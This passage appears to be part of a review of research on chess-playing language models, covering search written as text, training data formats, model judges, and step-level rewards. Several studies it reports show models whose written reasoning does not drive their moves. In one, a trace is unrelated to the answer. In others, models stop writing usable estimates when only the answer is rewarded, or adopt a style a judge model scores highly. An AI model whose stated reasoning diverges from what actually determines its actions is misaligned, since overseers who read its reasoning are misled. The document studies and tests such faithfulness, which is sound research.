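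Internal search is closer to what a reasoning model does. Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned the same network to write the whole tree in a single answer, without a program to manage it. The prompt specifies a depth and a breadth. The network first lists the legal moves with their values. It then takes the best few in turn, updates the board, evaluates the replies, and goes deeper if the prompt asks for it. Finally, it carries the values back to the candidates and names a move. Here is a simplified version for the example position, with invented values that give White's winning chance in percent:

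```
Task         depth 1, breadth 2, White to move
Candidates   e1e5 50    h2h3 25    (and 15 others)
After e1e5   new board    replies: d8d1 0     h7h6 50
After h2h3   new board    replies: e5c6 25    h7h6 50
Carried back e1e5 0     h2h3 25
Answer       h2h3
```

In this illustration, the network's initial evaluation of Rxe5 does not account for the mate, but its evaluation of Black's check does. A short tree helps only if the evaluations account for moves beyond the end of the tree in this way. If the values were material counts, the tree would need a depth of 3 to reach the mate, and Schultz and colleagues tested playing strength only up to a depth of 2.

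The fine-tuning used about four million search examples, built from positions that Stockfish had evaluated. Afterwards the network wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and its rating rose as the trees grew, up to a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2. In one printed example, the network's first list ranked a move to d6 highest, but after following its top three candidates one step further, it chose a capture on g6, the only winning move. The researchers stopped each game once one side was 12 pawns ahead, so the ratings measure how well the network gained an advantage, not how well it finished games. In won positions, it sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly.

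These results are evidence that text can support a search. They are weaker evidence that this network chose its moves from the tree, because a larger tree also gives it more tokens to compute with. The training data does not force the network to use the tree either. Since the values came from Stockfish, the first list in a training example would usually have pointed to the right move already, and the network could often have found that move by copying the top of the list. The change from d6 to g6 suggests that the network learned more than copying. A direct test would be to change the value of d8d1 in the illustration from 0 to 50 and see whether the network takes the knight.

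### Best moves and best lines

General language models start with much weaker chess knowledge. Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared several kinds of chess text on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find which best prepare such a model for reinforcement learning. The two that worked best contain no prose. In the "Best Move" data, the model sees a board and immediately answers with one move. In the "Best Line" data, it writes the next 4 to 6 plies of best play and the resulting change in centipawns, as in `e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4` followed by −21.

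For the main comparison, they fine-tuned one model on 60 million tokens of mostly best moves and another on 60 million tokens of mostly best lines. The rest of each mixture was other chess text. They trained a third model on the first mixture and then the second. They then used reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems of four kinds: finding a good move unaided, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The models wrote a trace before each answer, but the training rewarded only the answer and its format.

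The table shows the results after reinforcement learning, except where it gives two figures.

| Measure | Best moves | Best lines | Best moves, then best lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided moves that were legal | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of those legal moves (0 worst, 1 best) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Correct answers on the two five-move tasks | 60%, 58% | 57%, 62% | 62%, 64% |
| Checkmates found in unusual positions | 5.3% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
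| Judge's score for the reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning | 5.0, 2.2 | 4.9, 5.1 | 5.1, 4.8 |

The first two models were about equally strong, although the best-move model was better at finding a move unaided. In a position with 30 legal moves, a rank of 0.82 is roughly the sixth-best move and 0.75 the eighth-best. The best-line model improved more steadily during reinforcement learning.

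The models differed much more in their reasoning. The judge's score, which averages 1-to-10 ratings of how effective, efficient and faithful the reasoning is, fell sharply for the best-move model and held steady for the best-line model. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report the same contrast for faithfulness alone, defined as agreement between the answer and the trace. One trace from the best-move model contains a suggestion to move the king to f2 and a vague remark about activating the rooks, then ends. The answer is the pawn move b2b3, which does not appear in the trace.

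That trace contains no argument for the move, so it isn't a rationalisation. The model chose the move without using the trace and wrote text unrelated to it. Its moves had improved greatly during reinforcement learning without its traces becoming longer.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the best-move model had strong internal chess ability but little skill at putting its reasoning into words. The best-line data, they suggest, may teach a model how the board changes from move to move and how to evaluate the resulting position, which lets it write reasoning that is relevant to its decision. They didn't test this possible explanation by looking inside the models.

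The format of the best-line data complicates this explanation. Each answer gives the best move before the rest of the line, so during fine-tuning the continuation can't help the model choose that move. The model therefore learns to work out what follows from a move rather than to choose one by looking ahead. It could use this skill in a trace to test candidates, but it could equally well settle on a move first and then write a plausible continuation for it. The judge would score both traces as faithful.

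The contrast was also less clear in smaller runs. With 15 million tokens of fine-tuning text and half as much reinforcement learning, the judge's average score fell from 4.6 to 2.1 for a model trained on best moves and from 4.2 to 2.4 for one trained on best lines. Because the average combines three ratings, faithfulness may still have differed. But training on lines did not by itself prevent a decline in the general quality of the model's reasoning, and the difference between the large runs may partly reflect scale or chance. The third model, trained first on single moves and then on lines, kept a score near 5, so the early training did no lasting harm.

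### What the model judge measured

The judge was another language model, gpt-oss-120b. Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared its faithfulness ratings with those of two experts from their own team. The correlation was 0.68 with the first expert, on 96 traces, and 0.43 with the second, on 73. That agreement is enough to detect a large drop across hundreds of traces, but too little to rely on the rating of a single trace. Readers can confirm a mismatch as plain as the b2b3 example without an expert.

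The researchers told the judge to ignore factual errors, which they measured separately, so a model could score well for reasoning that didn't match the actual position. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.3 for its reasoning, higher than any of the models they trained from it, although only 12% of the moves named in its traces were legal.

Language models also tend to favour their own text, so the score of 7.0 that gpt-oss-120b gave its own reasoning is hard to compare with the others. The researchers therefore left its traces out of the comparison with the experts.

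The tests of playing strength have limits too. In full games, the final model played poorly against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this was because they had trained it mostly on middlegame and endgame positions, leaving it weak in the opening. Reinforcement learning also taught the models to fall back on trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling the king or a rook, which are usually legal and rarely disastrous. On the task of finding a move unaided, the best-line model gave a trivial move 25% of the time, compared with 12% for the best-move model. The final model was better than gpt-oss-120b at finding good moves, but it found only 14.8% of the checkmates in unusual positions, while gpt-oss-120b found 78.3%.

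### Text that imitates a search

If training on lines helps, training on a complete search might help more. Dionisopoulos and colleagues wrote a program that uses Stockfish to generate text describing such a search. The program selects candidate moves, follows them with replies and further moves, and turns the tree into sentences using a large bank of phrases. It imitates alpha-beta pruning, in which an engine abandons a branch once it's clear that the branch can't affect the choice.

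In one sample, a queen move has a static score of +605 centipawns. The text then goes through two black replies and White's answers to them, and arrives at a value of −56 against best play. Another candidate drops to −464 and is rejected with a remark about not liking "this direction". These traces carry out minimax backup in words, with real engine scores and no invented moves.

They did worse as training data than traces written by Llama 4 Maverick, which often contained errors about the board. The researchers kept Maverick's traces if the final answer was good enough. The table compares models after 15 million tokens of fine-tuning and the same amount of reinforcement learning.

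| Fine-tuning text | Unaided moves that were legal | Average rank of those moves | Score for listing legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search in words | 67% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick's selected traces | 73% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Single best moves | 93% | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A rank of 0.53 is little better than picking a legal move at random. The search text helped the model list legal moves but didn't teach it to choose well among them.

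To find out why, Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a separate model with 0.5 billion parameters on a sample of each text. They measured the share of tokens in unseen samples that it predicted with a probability above 0.995. For the search text, this share rose from 4% before training to 71% afterwards, compared with 29% for best moves and 24% for best lines. The predictable tokens were mostly stock phrases. The moves and their scores, which require chess knowledge, made up a small part of the text, so the model had little left to learn from most of each example.

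Predictability can't be the whole reason. The researchers also trained a model on explanations in which a language model describes how an engine's line would turn out. Only 10% of the tokens in these explanations became predictable, but the trained model had an average rank of just 0.54. Such explanations can contain false statements, which may have cancelled out the benefit of more varied text. Small amounts of every kind of text, including the imitation searches, were still useful when combined with best moves or best lines.

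The failure can also be reconciled with the success of internal search, where a network became stronger by learning from written trees. That network already evaluated positions very well before it saw its first tree, and it then saw millions of trees made of moves, boards and values instead of sentences. A general model with poor chess evaluations gains little from learning to compare them. The traces of Shen and colleagues' small chess models also contain no stock phrases, because they consist only of moves.

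### Explanations written with the answer in hand

In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, C1, on explanations that another language model wrote from a chess engine's solutions. The engine, Stockfish, solved about 40,000 puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash received each solution, along with hints such as the tactical theme, and wrote 4 to 10 sentences that led up to the best move as if it were discovering the move itself. The researchers instructed it not to show that it already knew the answer, a method they call feigned discovery. After training C1 on these explanations, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct first move.

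After training on chess, C1 solved 48.1% of 900 test puzzles, up from almost none. Its teacher solved 40.8% when it wasn't given the solutions, and GPT-5 solved 76.7%. C1 wrote an average of 178 tokens per puzzle, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model, wrote about 14,400 and solved 14.6%.

The training text is a rationalisation by design, because the teacher already had the move when it wrote it. Tang and colleagues had the teacher write as if the move were unknown, to avoid teaching C1 merely to justify answers. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 puzzles, removing this pretence lowered the score from about 20% to 16.3%. The wording of the training text seems to have mattered, although the difference is only about two standard errors.

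C1 itself never sees the solution, so its explanations could still help it find the move. Alternatively, it could have learned to recognise the move from the board, as the best-move model did, and to write an explanation that leads up to it. Training another copy on the same puzzles with the moves alone would show how much the explanations helped C1 learn. Even if they helped a lot, C1 might not need to write them when it plays. To test that, researchers would have to alter its explanations and see whether its moves change.

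Reinforcement learning raised the score on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65%, but the score on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the traces for hard puzzles may not explain why the solutions work. With only 100 expert puzzles, the fall could easily be due to chance, but the doubt is still reasonable, since a teacher that can't solve a puzzle may also fail to explain the solution it receives.

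### Rewards for each written step

Kim and colleagues addressed the problem through the reward. They first fine-tuned their models on 10,000 synthetic traces that compare three candidate moves and then name the one with the highest winning chance. For each candidate, the traces give a continuation, a winning chance and a score in pawns, and note any capture or check. Every claim has a predictable form, so a program can extract it and compare it with Stockfish's analysis, without a language model as judge.

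During reinforcement learning, the total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{form}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{7}w_k r_k$$

The first term rewards the right format. The second is the winning chance after the chosen move, estimated by the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search. The sum covers seven kinds of written claim: captures, checks, forced mates, pawn scores, winning chances, continuations, and whether the model chose the candidate for which it wrote the highest winning chance. Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

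A numerical claim earns full credit if it is close to the engine's value, and less as the difference $d$ grows. For winning chances, in percentage points, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & d\le 0.1\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{d-0.1}{9.9} & 0.1<d\le 10\\[2pt] 0 & d>10\end{cases}$$

Suppose the engine gives White a 25% chance after h3 in the example position, and the trace gives 28%. The claim is off by 3 points and earns about 0.71. A claim that White has a 50% chance after Rxe5 earns nothing, because the true chance is close to zero.

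A continuation gets credit only if the move under analysis is right. The next four plies are then worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and credit stops at the first ply that differs from Stockfish's line. If the trace follows Rxe5 with Rd1+ and then the illegal Kh2, it gets 0.4 for Rd1+. This weighting favours the nearest plies, so a model can get a good part of the reward with only the first reply right.

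The weights $w_k$ change during training. If $\mu_k$ is the model's recent average reward for claim $k$, the weight is proportional to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$, where $T$ controls how strongly the weights differ, and each weight has a minimum. Claims that the model gets wrong more often therefore get more weight. All seven weights started at about 0.14. The weight for checks fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 training steps because the model quickly learned to recognise them. The weight for continuations rose to 0.24, the highest of all, because lines remained the hardest part of the trace to get right, and the model still earned less than 0.05 out of 1 for them.

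Kim and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the final move. Their test positions came from puzzles, and the prompt included a list of legal moves. "Consistency" in the table is the share of positions in which the model named as best the move for which it had written the highest winning chance.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Consistency | Average error in winning chances |
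|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Final move rewarded | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Steps rewarded too | 53.6% | 97.8% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 35 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Final move rewarded | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Steps rewarded too | 54.5% | 98.5% | 29 points |
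| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning only | 16.4% | 96.4% | 36 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Final move rewarded | 54.6% | 0.0% | 100 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Steps rewarded too | 54.4% | 96.8% | 24 points |

All three models started with consistent traces, which became inconsistent when only the final move earned a reward. Their incoherence was therefore not inevitable. The evaluation counts a missing winning chance as an error of 100 points, so Qwen3-4B's average error of 100 means it had practically stopped writing usable winning chances. It still found the best move as often as the version that wrote them.

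That equality counts somewhat against the search account. If comparing written winning chances were an important way of finding good moves, the models that did it properly should have played clearly better. Rewarding the steps raised the estimated Elo rating from 1670 to 1706 for Qwen3-8B and from 1670 to 1744 for the DeepSeek model, but made no difference for Qwen3-4B. On these puzzles, the models could reach nearly the same strength with or without an orderly comparison. Some traces also relied on the # sign that marks checkmates in the list of legal moves. Positions like the example, where the best move is a quiet one, would be a harder test.

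When training rewards only the answer, incidental settings such as the length limit can affect what the model writes. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way without first teaching it a format, and varied the maximum length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model often wrote long traces that went through the legal moves without much analysis. With a limit of 1,024, its traces settled at about 200 tokens and it was about as accurate. With a limit of 512, it failed to learn the task.

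When GPT-4o-mini graded the reasoning traces to set the reward during training, the model began to write in an informal, self-questioning style. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini scored this style as careful thought. Two other judges preferred the traces from the model whose claims a program had checked.

### Consistent text and text that causes the move

The high consistency of the models trained with step rewards is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the training rewarded consistency itself. A model can earn that reward by picking its move first and then giving that move the highest number.

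In an experiment described in an appendix to their paper, Kim and colleagues inserted errors into chess traces and counted how often the final move changed. They either replaced the move named in the conclusion with another candidate or changed the order of the written winning chances.

| Training | Move changed after a new conclusion | Move changed after reordered winning chances |
|---|---|---|
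| Final move rewarded | 57.8% | 41.5% |
| Steps rewarded too | 83.6% | 93.6% |

In the models trained with step rewards, reordering the numbers changed the move in more than nine positions out of ten. It should have had little effect if the models had chosen a move beforehand and fitted the numbers to it. This is the best evidence so far that training can make a chess model's choice depend on what it writes. It also fits the view that text with no effect on the choice comes largely from training, since the two versions had the same architecture and fine-tuning but differed in what reinforcement learning rewarded.

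The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The models rewarded only for the final move often gave all candidates nearly the same winning chance or gave none at all, so their lower figure partly reflects a lack of usable numbers to reorder rather than a failure to follow them. The results also lack a control with an irrelevant change of similar size, which would show how often the move changes just because the text was edited. The gap between 41.5% and 93.6% is probably too large for this effect to explain, unless the step-trained models are also much more sensitive to any edit.

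Kim and colleagues also say that step rewards made the models more robust to changes in the prompt, but their figures don't support this. When the prompt allowed free-form reasoning, accuracy fell slightly more with step rewards (from 54.2% to 49.4%) than without them (from 51.8% to 47.7%). This would not be surprising in a model that depends more on its usual format.

A model that relies on its written lines will also act on the errors in them. The step-trained Qwen3-8B model's estimates of winning chances were still off by 22 points on average, counting omissions. Such errors would not have affected the model that wrote about the king and then played b2b3, because its move did not depend on what it wrote.

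Of the training studies discussed here, only the one by Kim and colleagues appears to have tested whether the text causes the move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues measured whether the text and the move agree, and the results for internal search and C1 concern playing strength. Queen, the model that learned to explain its moves with the help of Leela's network, does not appear to have been tested for this either. Parfenova found that swapping explanations affected a model's preferences, but the swapped-in text came from another model.

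Even the positive result supports both the comparison account and the search account. A model can estimate each candidate move's winning chance after little analysis of the position, then compare the estimates and ignore the continuations written beside them. The low reward that the models received for continuations gives some reason to suspect this.

The fixed format would make it easy to test whether the model uses its written lines, because each line comes before the winning chance for the same move. In the example position, an experimenter could take a trace that follows Rxe5 with Rd1+ Re1 Rxe1#, replace that line with the harmless reply h6, and let the model regenerate everything after it. If the model now gave Rxe5 a high winning chance and took the knight, the written line would have determined the winning chance, which would have determined the move. If the winning chance stayed near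 zero, the model would have judged the capture without using the line.
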